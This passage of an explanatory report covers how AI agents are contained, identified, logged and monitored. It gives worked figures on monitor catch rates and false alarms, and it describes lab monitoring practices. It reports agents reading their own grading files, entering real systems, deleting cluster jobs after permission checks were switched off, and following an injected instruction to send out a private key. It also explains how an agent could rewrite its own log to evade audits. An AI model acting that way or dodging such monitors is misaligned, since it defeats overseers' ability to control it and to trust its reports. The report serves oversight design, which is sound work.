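Containment acts before harm occurs, and it works even if nobody recognises that an action is bad or knows whether the agent was mistaken or manipulated. A prompt, by contrast, can describe a boundary but cannot enforce it, as Ariel Assaraf points out in the Help Net Security interview *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*. Assaraf runs Coralogix, which sells monitoring software and puts a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. The checkpoint might allow a read-only query, require approval for a change and block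 a destructive action.

OpenAI describes a coding agent that reads text telling it to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. If the agent can propose changes but not put them into production, and the repository's rules block unsafe ones, the damage is contained even if the agent obeys the text. Occasional spot checks may well be enough for an agent that only drafts answers from public leaflets.

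But limiting an agent's access does not prevent it from making mistakes with the access it has. The bank's agent that opened an account after a failed credit check used only the access its job required. A rule in the account system requiring a credit score would have stopped it, if someone had thought of it, but no sandbox would have. Srikumar and Nguyen argue more generally that constraints depend on predicting failures, while monitoring is for the failures people can't predict.

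This somewhat understates the value of containment, because an agent with no route to the production database cannot damage it through any failure, predicted or not. But the bank has to know every route the agent has, and it can miss one because of a forgotten credential or a configuration error. Assaraf cites a security test in which a configuration error gave an agent internet access, and the agent entered three real systems. Visibility therefore includes checking that an agent's reach is as narrow as intended.

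An agent's permissions also grow over time. OpenAI warns that an update may let a connection that only reads data today change that data as well. People add tools for one project and forget to remove them. An agent that gains one tool a month and loses none has 24 after two years, so someone checking for risky combinations would have 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three to review. Hardy saw something similar at Tymshare, where the rule for when a program could open a file eventually needed 14 "ands" and "ors".

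The tightest limits make agents less useful. Assaraf says requiring human approval for every action on live systems made agents nearly useless during emergencies, because they could not even do routine diagnosis. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work lead people to use less controlled tools. Suppliers also have reasons to loosen limits. In 2026 Willison noted that "auto mode", which Anthropic introduced partly to reduce approval fatigue, had replaced step-by-step approval as Claude Code's default on several paid plans.

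Limits and monitoring also reduce losses in different ways. Suppose a payments agent can send at most £10,000 a day, and a fault makes it send the full amount to the wrong account every day. The bank loses £900,000 if nobody notices for 90 days, but £10,000 if a monitor raises the alarm after one day. The largest possible loss is the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before someone stops the payments, so the bank can halve it by halving either one.

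## Identifying agents and recording what they do

When a bank discovers a wrong payment, it has to find out whether an AI agent made it and, if so, which agent and who had allowed it. The bank can stop the right agent quickly only if the payment carries an agent identifier, a mark that shows others that an action came from an AI agent and which agent it was or whose. To work out what went wrong, the bank also needs a record of what the agent did.

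### What an identifier can carry

An identifier may indicate only that the sender is an AI agent, which is enough for a customer who wants to know whether she is dealing with a machine. But if a bank's agent sends a credit database a thousand faulty queries an hour, the firm that runs the database needs to know which agent to block and whom to call. A more specific identifier would include the agent's individual number and the name of the bank that deployed it.

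Chan and colleagues set out three choices in designing an identifier for agents. Designers first decide whether to mark everything an agent produces or only significant actions, such as purchases. A picture can carry a watermark, while a request to another program can carry a line of text in its header, the part of a web request that describes the sender. Designers also decide who can see the identifier, which for a payment could be the bank, the other party or both. Finally, they decide whether it identifies one particular agent or only shows that some agent took part.

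An identifier can also link to an "agent card". The card might list the model's evaluation results and past incidents, the agent's goal, tools and permissions, the companies and people responsible for it, and whether a person or another agent started it. If customers report that an agent is running a financial scam, a regulator could match the identifier on the transactions to the card and ask the deployer to shut the agent down. Fuller cards are more useful but more intrusive, so Chan and colleagues would ask for more detail where the activity is riskier.

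### How a signature ties a request to an operator

Anyone can type the bank's name into a header. A cryptographic signature makes the name much harder to fake, and it works in four steps:

1. The operator creates a pair of matching keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other.
2. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to compute a signature over chosen parts of the request, such as the web address and the time.
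3. The website looks up the operator's public key.
4. The website uses that key to check the signature against the request it received.

The signature check fails if someone has altered a signed part of the request or signed it with a different key. An expiry time limits how long an attacker could reuse a copied request.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, defines a general format for such signatures in RFC 9421. Web Bot Auth applies this format to bots and agents, and checks signed requests against registered public keys, according to *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026). Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, already recognises signed agents through its own programme. The standards for signing automated traffic are at an earlier stage. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for websites to set terms for agents,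 cites version 00 of an IETF working group's draft on these signatures and a separate draft on a registry for Web Bot Auth.

A valid signature shows that the sender had the operator's private key. Xu and Li point out that it does not show that a language model took part, because an ordinary script could use the same key. It also does not show that a customer authorised the request. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes extra headers in which an agent would declare its identity, the user it represents and its intent. One header would carry a token that links the agent to the user's existing account without revealing who the user is. A website could verify the token but would have to trust the agent's statement of its intent.

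### Agents that do not identify themselves

An unsigned request may come from a person, a simple script or an agent whose operator chose not to sign it. Most agents seem not to sign their requests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. It found no documentation that 21 of the 30 disclosed by default that they were AI, though some may do so without documenting it. Six products used home or local internet addresses and browser labels like Chrome's, which make their traffic look like a person's.

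Services can pressure operators by refusing agents that lack an identifier. Chan and colleagues suggest that financial institutions might accept only agents with identifiers from certain trusted deployers. An agent could still use an institution's website as a person would, and the institution would then have to detect the agent or ask for proof of human identity. The agent might supply that proof with a forged or stolen document.

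Xu and Li tested two ways to recognise agents without a signature. They gave eight language models 100 reading-comprehension challenges that simple scripts should find difficult, and the models answered 96.5% correctly, using 1,647 tokens (word fragments) on average. Such challenges could help a service admit agents and keep scripts out, but they would not expose an agent posing as a person, because it has no reason to take the test.

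Their other method identifies agents by their behaviour. They recorded 720 visits to shopping sites by twelve people, six kinds of bot and three kinds of agent, and their classifiers reached an average accuracy of 95.8% on tasks that were not in the training data. That may be too low for a busy website. Suppose a site receives 100,000 visits a day, 2,000 of them from agents, and a classifier recognises 95.8% of the agents but wrongly labels 4.2% of the other visitors as agents. It would correctly label 1,916 visits as coming from agents and wrongly label another 4,116, so about two-thirds of the visits it attributed to agents would come from people or other bots. Operators who want to avoid detection could also change how their agents behave.

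If identifiers were compulsory and useful services turned away every agent without an approved one, users would have to choose among approved deployers, which might log far too much or serve some users badly. Chan and colleagues suggest free, open-source identifiers that people could attach to agents they run themselves, with independent bodies to certify them. They take Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites, as their example. They also suggest requiring identifiers only for risky services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens.

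### One entry in a trace

An identifier helps people find the responsible operator, but they need the trace to learn what happened. The table shows an invented entry for the bank agent that opened an account after a failed credit check.

| Field | Entry | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 March 2026, 10:02:14 | Establish whether an approval came before the action |
| Agent | Account-opening agent 4071, run 88213 | Find the other entries from the same run |
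| Model version | The model's name and release | Look for the same fault in other agents |
| Input | The application, the bank's instructions and the empty reply from the credit database | See what information the model had |
| Tool | The program that opens accounts | Identify which system changed |
| Arguments | The applicant's name, a £500 overdraft | See exactly what the agent requested |
| Result | "Account created", with a number | Check the outcome against the account system |
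| Data touched | The passport file, the application, the new account | Find out whose data the agent used |
| Authority relied on | The agent's login; overdraft policy, version 3 | Judge whether the bank allowed the action |

The input field should contain what the model received. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from what the agent could have looked up. If the bank's agent had access to a fraud list but never opened it, someone reading the entry "fraud list available" might wrongly conclude that the agent had checked the list.

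The last field, which records the version of the policy in force, is the easiest to leave out because the other eight already describe the action in full. An investigator could use those eight to see that the agent granted a £500 overdraft without a credit score, but not to tell whether it broke a rule. The bank might have waived the credit score requirement for existing customers that week, so the investigator needs to know which version of the policy applied at 10:02.

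### Whether an action was allowed

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a firm states that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. To make the statement testable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March, under version 3 of a named policy. That policy requires a person to approve a grant before the agent sends such an email. The grant is a permission, issued by the firm's authorisation server, that names the recipient and the attachment. An auditor can compare the agent's log with the authorisation server's record of grants and the mail gateway's record of deliveries.

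All three records agree on one email, so it complied with the policy. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, under an employee's account. The gateway delivered the email, but the authorisation server has no grant for it. If the server's record is complete, this email broke the policy and the firm's claim is false. The confirmation shows only that someone or something pressed a button under that account, but a reader with only the agent's log could easily have mistaken it for an approval.

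The agent's log contains no grant for a third email, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. Zhao returns "undecidable" for this email because the grant may have existed.

Confirming a claim about every email an agent sent requires evidence about all of them, although one proven exception is enough to refute it. A list of the agent's permissions isn't evidence of what it sent.

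### What shared formats include and omit

If every supplier uses its own format, an investigator has to translate the logs before comparing them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats for monitoring data, publishes conventions for generative AI. The 2025 versions have fields for the type of operation, the model, the agent, the conversation, the tool and the number of tokens. Instructions, messages, tool arguments and tool results are optional because they may be sensitive or very long. A bank could therefore follow the conventions and record that its agent called the account-opening program without recording whose account it opened or how large the overdraft was. The conventions have no standard field for a person's approval or for the policy in force.

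An IETF draft of September 2026 on managing agents' identities, known as AIMS, deals with permission more directly. Under it, a confirmation in an agent's own interface does not by itself count as authorisation. But as Zhao notes, the draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not its arguments, such as an email's recipient. An auditor with only those fields could not tell whether an agent permitted to email the firm's lawyer had emailed a newspaper instead. The draft also leaves each deployer to write its own policy.

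International and European standards on AI logging were close to completion in September 2026. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) still calls for a common way to represent events, so that investigators can use traces from different systems. A shared format would make records easier to compare, but it would not add information that was never recorded.

### Logs that an agent can change

An agent that can run code may be able to edit the file that contains its own log. A common defence is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. Each entry in the chain gets a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

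hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone alters entry 3, h₃ and all later fingerprints no longer match. However, an agent that controls the whole file could alter the entry and recompute the rest of the chain. To detect this, another party has to keep a copy of a recent fingerprint, which the rewritten chain would not match.

Even a perfectly protected chain cannot reveal an action that was never recorded in it. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends a third, unapproved email and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, including their fingerprints and signatures, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases and can never soundly confirm that every email was approved.

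Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues with 28 cases of omitted or fabricated log entries. A hash chain over the log that the agent's software kept about itself flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

The remedy is a second record that the agent cannot write, such as the mail gateway's list of deliveries. Someone then has to compare the two records, looking for deliveries missing from the agent's log and logged emails that the gateway never delivered. This works only if every email passes through the gateway. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a similar comparison, in which separate programs capture an agent's tool calls, typed commands and file changes. Another program compares these with the agent's own account and scores its accuracy.

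### Recording from outside the agent

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs an agent in an isolated virtual machine and monitors it at the level of the operating system. The program records the agent's network traffic and its system calls, which are the requests that programs make to open a file, start another program or contact another computer. The monitoring also covers every program that the agent starts.

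The difference matters because a trace records one tool call as a single step. In an example by Bühler and colleagues, an attacker adds an instruction to an agent's guidance files telling it to run a script before reporting its results. The trace shows one successful command. The system calls show that the script opened the user's private login key and then connected to an outside computer. In an ordinary run, one step in the trace covered 35 connections to a database of academic papers.

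The researchers also looked for unexpected behaviour in runs that appeared successful. They tested three models on 77 tasks, three times each, and kept the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the tests. Two of the researchers read the reports and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of the 88, which the test results alone would not have shown. In six of those 16, the agent had read the files used to grade it.

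Recording from outside has limits too. AgentSpy leaves out some very frequent system calls to keep its logs manageable, and the logs do not show who authorised an action. Recording a fault also does not guarantee that the program will recognise it. Its automatic rules caught 14 of the 18 attacks that the agent carried out, and the four they missed changed a setting inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work. Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown, but with ten runs in each condition they could have detected only a large one. All their experiments used OpenAI's Codex as the agent software.

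Deployers cannot obtain some of the missing evidence on their own. Bühler and colleagues note that some model providers return the model's reasoning in encrypted form, so the trace shows the agent's actions but not the reasoning behind them. If the bank's provider did this, the bank could still see the empty credit result and the new account. To find out whether the reasoning mentioned the empty result, it would have to ask the provider, which holds the key.

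### Work that passes between organisations

Suppose the bank's agent asks an agent at the credit firm for a score, and the firm's agent asks a third company for the applicant's payment history. Even if all three companies log their own part correctly, there may be no way to show that the third company's search was for the bank's applicant. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes this as a general problem in which each step is authorised and logged, but investigators cannot reliably work out which steps belonged to the same delegated task.

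They can try to match entries by time. If the third company handles 7,200 searches an hour and its clock may be up to five seconds ahead of or behind the credit firm's, each request has about 20 possible matches. A shared task number would identify the right one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every hand-off record include a number for the whole workflow, one for the task that made the request, the identities of both agents, the permissions used and the outcome.

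The records also have to track authority as it passes from one agent to the next. *SARC* (2026) proposes that each agent in a chain should have only the permissions that everyone above it also has. For example, if the bank may see credit scores and payment histories, and the credit firm's agent may see payment histories and addresses, a search on the bank's behalf may use only payment histories. If an entry recorded only that "the agent decided", a reviewer could not tell from it who had delegated the decision. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) adds that a reviewer must be able to check whether each access was authorised when it happened. If the bank withdrew a permission at 10:00, a search at 10:02 was unauthorised even if the bank restored the permission at noon.

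Whether a company can obtain such records depends on who governs the other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents. If that organisation is the bank, it can require every agent to pass on the task number. In the second, several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, and the bank depends on the others to follow them. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, where there may be no common authority and the bank may not know who runs the other agent. The framework lists standards for agent identity among the infrastructure that is still missing. Without them, a log might contain a correct task number next to a name that nobody can verify.

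### What it costs to keep the records

Storage is cheaper than one might expect. If a company runs 1,000 agents, each agent makes 500 tool calls a day and each record takes 20 kilobytes, the company stores

1,000 × 500 × 20 kilobytes = 10 gigabytes a day

or about 1.8 terabytes in six months. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping all of it would cost about $36 a month.

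If the company also stored the full context, meaning all the text the model received before each call, at 400 kilobytes per call it would store 200 gigabytes a day, or about 36 terabytes in six months. That is 20 times as much and would cost about $730 a month at the same price.

Much of this would be repetition, because the model usually receives the earlier conversation again at every call, along with whatever is new. If a run has 39 calls and each adds 20 kilobytes, the context grows from 20 to 780 kilobytes and averages 400. A company that stored only the additions would need 20 kilobytes per call and could rebuild every context from them. If the software shortened or summarised the conversation during the run, the company would also have to record those changes to know what the model received.

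These sums cover storage alone. Making the records searchable and paying people to examine them could cost far more.

### The privacy objection

Full logging means copying whatever an agent reads, which for a personal assistant might include medical letters and private messages. Anyone who stole the log could read this material without access to the original systems. Chan and colleagues also warn of surveillance by governments and deployers, because agents' activity passes through a few companies and may be easier to watch than people's. Many business customers already ask providers not to keep their data.

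One reply is to vary how much detail is recorded. Chan and colleagues suggest that low-risk agents might need only summaries or samples, while a regulator might require a complete record from an agent in a high-risk setting. Access to the records can also vary. A researcher might see statistics, an auditor might see records without names, and an investigator might have to show a compelling need before seeing a named person's file. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) would let people affected by an action see only that action, along with the claimed basis for it, the responsible provider and a way to seek a remedy.

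A company can also record a document's hash instead of the document itself. In Zhao's example, the gateway records the hash of each attachment, so an auditor can confirm, without reading the file, that the agent sent the approved one. Hashing protects short pieces of data less well, because a computer can try every possible value. A nine-digit passport number has only a billion possible values, and a computer could hash each one until it found a match.

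Keeping logs only briefly leaves less data to steal or misuse. Chan and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google's "no-logging" option for business customers still kept logs for 72 hours. If the company in the storage example kept full contexts for three days, it would hold 600 gigabytes at a time instead of 36 terabytes. But a customer who first notices a wrong charge on a quarterly statement would complain long after the company had deleted the evidence, and bias in hiring may take years to appear. A company could compromise by deleting the passport images and conversations early and keeping the actions, arguments and approvals for longer.

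Analysts can also work with totals, adding a little random noise so that nobody can infer much about any one person. The bank could publish refusal rates by age group without releasing any applications. It would still need individual records to settle a dispute over one account.

In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) suggest limiting visibility according to whom an action affects. They examined the code of twelve open-source projects and interviewed ten people who had built or modified AI companions, which are agents that people treat as friends or partners. Several participants chose not to read everything their agents wrote. One rarely interfered with her agent's diaries, but stepped in when the agent revealed her occupation on a public forum. Another set up an email channel partly to avoid reading her agent's letters, although the agent was sending them to real people.

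Feng and colleagues conclude that users need not review an agent's diaries. Records about the user should remain open to inspection and correction, as should actions with effects outside the relationship, such as public posts, messages to other people and purchases. The ten participants were all women recruited through one social media platform, and nearly all were in romantic relationships with their agents, so their preferences may not be typical. Some companions also reuse their diaries as input, so an unread entry could influence an outside action, such as a later message to a stranger.

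At a bank, this rule would exempt very little, because almost everything the account-opening agent does affects an applicant. The bank could delete the model's working notes and keep the records of the failed credit query and the new account. Those records would be enough to show that the agent had opened the account without a credit score. But the deleted notes would include the model's statement "credit check passed", which is the best clue to how the mistake happened.

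## Monitoring agents while they work

If someone had read the bank agent's trace before the customer could spend the overdraft, they would have found the failed credit check. Agents produce more traces than people can read, so companies increasingly have another AI model read them first. How much this helps depends on how much the monitor reads, how often it is right and how soon someone acts on its alerts.

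### Four measures of a monitor

Suppose a bank's agents run 10,000 sessions a month and a monitor examines 8,000 of them. An agent does something wrong in 20 of those 8,000. The monitor flags 15 of those 20 sessions and 40 of the other 7,980.

- Coverage is the share of agent activity that the monitor examines at all, here 80%.
- The catch rate is the share of faulty sessions that the monitor flags, out of those it examines. Here it is 15 out of 20, or 75%.
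- The false alarm rate is the share of sound sessions that the monitor flags, here 40 out of 7,980, or 0.5%.
- Detection delay is the time between an action and the moment a given party learns of it. If the agent opens an account at 10:02 and the bank's staff get an alert at 14:02, the delay is four hours for them, but it could be months for the applicant.

If faults are equally common in the sessions the monitor skips, it flags 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of all faulty sessions. The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false. In this example, the false alarm rate is 0.5%, but 40 of the 55 alerts (73%) are false.

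*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's plan for controlling the agents it uses internally. The company tracks coverage, recall (the catch rate) and time-to-response. These measures do not include false alarms, which largely determine how much work the monitor creates for people.

The catch rate is the hardest of these to measure, because nobody has a list of the faults that a monitor missed in real traffic. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic use synthetic attacks instead. These are transcripts containing harmful actions that a misaligned model (one pursuing goals its developer did not intend) might take. The catch rate on these attacks is informative only if they resemble real ones.

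Someone also has to decide what counts as a fault. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". If the bank has never decided whether existing customers need a credit check, a monitor cannot reliably tell whether an agent was wrong to skip one.

### Blocking beforehand and reviewing afterwards

Some monitors check each action before it takes effect. The Indian Express describes a design by METR in which an AI model reviews every action an agent proposes. If an action looks harmful, the monitor pauses the run and a person decides whether to approve it. METR found several ways this could fail. For instance, a harmful action might fall outside the monitor's criteria or never reach the monitor, or the person might wrongly approve it.

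Blocking can prevent harm entirely, but it slows the agent down. In the coding run described earlier, with 300 tool calls in 45 minutes, a two-second check on every call would add ten minutes. False alarms also accumulate over a long run. If the monitor stops one in a thousand acceptable calls, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one needless stop is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%.

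Other monitors read the trace after the agent has acted. The laboratories call this offline or asynchronous monitoring. It doesn't slow the agent, and the monitor can review the whole session. But by then the action has already taken effect (a bank may have opened an account, for example), and staff can only limit the damage. Shah and Flynn would accept delayed review for low-risk actions that people can reverse, but would require blocking for particularly dangerous ones, such as major cyber attacks.

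Later review can also find harm that is visible only across many interactions, such as click farming. To find such harm, Anthropic has a model summarise individual interactions and then summarise the summaries.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose agents run a million sessions in a month, ten of which are bad. A monitor examines every session, catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

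True alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9

False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Share of alerts that are true: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

The monitor classifies 99.9% of sessions correctly, but more than 99% of its alerts are false because sound sessions outnumber bad ones by about 100,000 to one. At that ratio, a 0.1% error rate on sound sessions produces far more alerts than the bad sessions do. If each alert takes half an hour to investigate, 1,009 alerts would take about 505 hours, or a month's work for three people, who would dismiss about 111 false alerts for every true one.

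The company could make the monitor less sensitive, but would then miss more bad sessions. Instead, it could add a filter that checks only the sessions the monitor has flagged. Suppose the filter keeps 95% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones.

True alerts: 9 × 0.95 = 8.55

False alerts: 1,000 × 0.02 = 20

Share of alerts that are true: 8.55 ÷ 28.55 ≈ 30%

People now receive about 29 alerts, of which about nine are true, and can investigate them all in under two working days. However, the overall catch rate falls from 90% to 85.5% because the filter discards some true alerts. The filter also cannot recover bad sessions that the monitor missed.

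### When two checks make the same mistakes

This calculation assumes that the monitor and the filter err independently. If engineers measured the filter's 2% figure on ordinary sessions, it may not hold for the sessions that reach the filter, because the monitor has already flagged all of those as suspicious. A legitimate security test, for example, contains many of the same commands as an attack. If the monitor and the filter are similar models, they will probably make the same mistakes.

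Suppose 300 of the 1,000 false alerts come from legitimate security tests, and the filter wrongly keeps 80% of them but still keeps only 2% of the other 700. People would then receive 240 + 14 = 254 false alerts instead of 20, and only about 3% of the alerts they received would be true.

Similar models may also overlook the same faults. Suppose a company runs two monitors on every session and investigates whenever either raises an alert. If each misses 10% of faults and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%. If they miss exactly the same faults, together they still miss 10%, and the second monitor catches no additional faults.

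Checks that use different evidence should have fewer errors in common. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that combines a classifier that reads the conversation with a probe that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text). In testing, each detected things the other could not. This result is encouraging but only indirect evidence about catching agents' faults, because the system looks for people seeking dangerous information.

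### Monitoring inside the laboratories

The most detailed published figures concern agents that developers use internally. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic and reviews it about 30 minutes later, based on a post OpenAI published in March 2026. The monitor is one of OpenAI's most capable reasoning models, and it reads the full conversation, including the chain of thought, the tool calls and their results. It led to about 1,000 moderate-severity escalations in five months.

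Thirty minutes is fast for a review, but an agent that makes 300 tool calls in 45 minutes can make another 200 in that time. Carlucci and colleagues also note that the review happens after the session ends. If the half hour starts then, the earliest actions in a 45-minute session are 75 minutes old when the review arrives.

A monitor with near-complete coverage can still miss many problems. According to GovAI, OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. But if employees notice only the obvious cases, the monitor could pass this test and miss the subtle ones.

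*Exstill* (2026), a review of how AI companies screen their traffic, reports that OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to customers, covering all tool use by its flagship model, Astra.

Anthropic reads a much smaller share of some kinds of internal traffic. A blog post about the company's latest risk report, *Anthropic’s August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives these sampling rates:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share examined |
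|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other internal API traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

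What a monitor reads can matter as much as the share of sessions it covers. Suppose a bank's agent reports "credit check passed" after the credit database returns an empty reply. A monitor that reads only the model's output could cover every session and still miss this fault, because the empty reply is in the model's input.

After the monitors flag a trace, another stage filters out false alarms, and people read what remains. Carlucci and colleagues, citing a risk report that Anthropic published in April 2026, say that people read roughly thirty summaries a week. The blog post's August figure is about 50 traces a week. At that pace, people would need about 20 weeks to read the 1,009 alerts in the example above, but less than a week to read the 29 that passed the filter.

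According to the blog post, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic that it sampled at 0.2%, or one request in 500. In another case, an employee's agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. None of these agents was under automated monitoring, and staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no monitoring record to confirm this.

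Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August 2026, reports that offline monitoring now extends to most other forms of internal agent use. The company could still be monitoring only a small sample of each.

GovAI also notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of attacks, a filter keeps 95% of those alerts, and reviewers recognise 80% of the attacks they see. The whole system catches 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 68% of attacks. If the monitor reads only a quarter of the traffic, this falls to 17%.

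Staged review can also help search old records. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million the scan flagged. Claude found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity. This is somewhat reassuring, but the known incidents may have been the easiest to find, as may the transcripts that OpenAI's employees flagged.

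Google DeepMind has published less about results. Its roadmap treats an agent like an employee who might turn against the company. It recommends stricter measures for models that are more capable of avoiding detection or causing harm. A prototype monitor has analysed a million coding tasks after the fact and passed its findings to people. Shah and Flynn report that most flagged events showed no hostile intent and often came from agents misunderstanding a request or being too eager to complete it. The company used what it learned to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent. This monitor can respond to problems such as unintended data deletion. The post gives no figures for the roadmap's three measures.

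### Monitors that fall behind

A monitor that works well today may work badly after the company replaces the agent's model. Carlucci and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the research organisation SaferAI among others, applied three methods from safety engineering to an imaginary AI company. They based the company's monitoring and review arrangements on public documents. One of the methods is a way to examine how ordinary variation can add up to a failure even when every part works as designed.

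When the imaginary company switches to a new model, its agents' behaviour changes at once, but the monitor is still tuned to the old model. Staff might not notice a drop in the catch rate from the number of alerts. If the catch rate in the earlier example fell from 90% to 60%, the monitor would produce about 1,006 alerts instead of 1,009. Repeating the synthetic attacks with every new model would be a better test.

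The monitor runs after the session, so its risk score may also arrive too late to influence a reviewer who has already accepted the agent's code. By then the reviewer has read the agent's own explanation of the code, and may only have checked that the code matches that explanation instead of judging the code independently.

Other changes are gradual. Staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, permission exceptions accumulate, and agents submit more code while the number of reviewers stays the same. Each decision may be reasonable, but the pressure to work faster and handle fewer alerts affects every safeguard at once. The company may believe that a careful reviewer will catch what the monitor misses, when the same pressure has weakened both review and monitoring.

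These are hypotheses about how monitoring could fail, since Carlucci and colleagues worked from public descriptions and did not observe a company at work. They also used a language model to help suggest possible failures. But companies could check for several of these failures by tracking coverage, response times and how long permission exceptions have been in place.

Gaps in monitoring can last for months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, for contractors rating its models' answers. About 133 million exchanges were affected. The same setting also switched off logging of the filters' alerts, according to the blog post on the risk report. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning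 misuse. These filters were for chats, not agents, but an agent monitor that is off also produces no alerts, and people may take that to mean nothing is wrong.

### Staged checks and their cost

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous requests and answers, increased computing costs by 23.7% and raised the share of harmless queries that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) says that both increases made the system less practical to deploy.

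Anthropic then had one classifier read questions and answers together, which cut successful attacks by more than half in tests with human attackers but required 50% more computing. It reduced the computing by checking in stages. A probe screens every exchange using numbers the model has already computed, and only suspicious exchanges go to a check that takes more computing. The complete system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

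The saving follows from a simple sum:

total cost = cost of the cheap check + share flagged × cost of the expensive check

If the first check uses 0.5% as much computing as the model, the second uses 25%, and the first sends 2% of exchanges to the second, the total is 0.5% + 0.02 × 25% = 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the total stays low mainly because few exchanges reach the second check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for finding objects in images, in which a simple test quickly rejected most candidates.

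*Exstill* points out a drawback of staging, which is that the second, more compute-intensive check examines only what the first check flags. If the first check catches 90% of faults, the system cannot catch more than 90%. Engineers can therefore set a low threshold for flagging in the first check, because a false alarm there uses some extra computing but does not stop any work.

Monitoring agents may well require more than 1% extra computing power. Anthropic's classifiers look for a few kinds of dangerous content, whereas a monitor for agents may have to follow hours of work and judge whether each step served the task. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI's monitoring of Astra uses significant computing power. A bank that uses a model through an API also can't build its own probe, because it has no access to the model's internal activations.

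Reconstructing events long afterwards is also expensive. In October 2026, The Indian Express reported that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day using AI to search 50 petabytes of data from recent agent incidents.

### Matching monitoring to risk

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies should monitor agents most closely where they could do the most harm. They say that engineering budgets, rather than risks, currently determine what companies monitor. An agent that summarises meetings needs less attention than one that checks loan applications.

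Suppose a bank can afford to check 100,000 agent sessions a month. Each month, its agents write a million meeting summaries and open 100,000 accounts, one per session. One in a thousand sessions of each kind goes wrong, costing £5 for a summary and £500 for an account. The monitor catches 90% of the faults in the sessions it checks, and catching a fault prevents the loss. If the bank spread its checks evenly, it would check 9% of sessions and prevent about £4,500 of losses. Checking every account and no summaries would prevent £45,000.

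It is hard to know in advance which agents are dangerous. Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents occurred in some of the traffic it sampled least. Agents' permissions also tend to grow, so the bank would have to monitor an agent more closely when the agent gains access to email or payments.

Random checks on low-risk agents can reveal some of these mistakes. If the bank examined 2,000 summaries a month and one in a hundred had a new fault, the sample would contain about 20 faulty ones. But if only one in 100,000 had the fault, the sample would have a 98% chance of containing none. Rare but serious faults therefore require either checking everything the agent does or setting tighter limits on what it can do.

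### The limits of human reviewers

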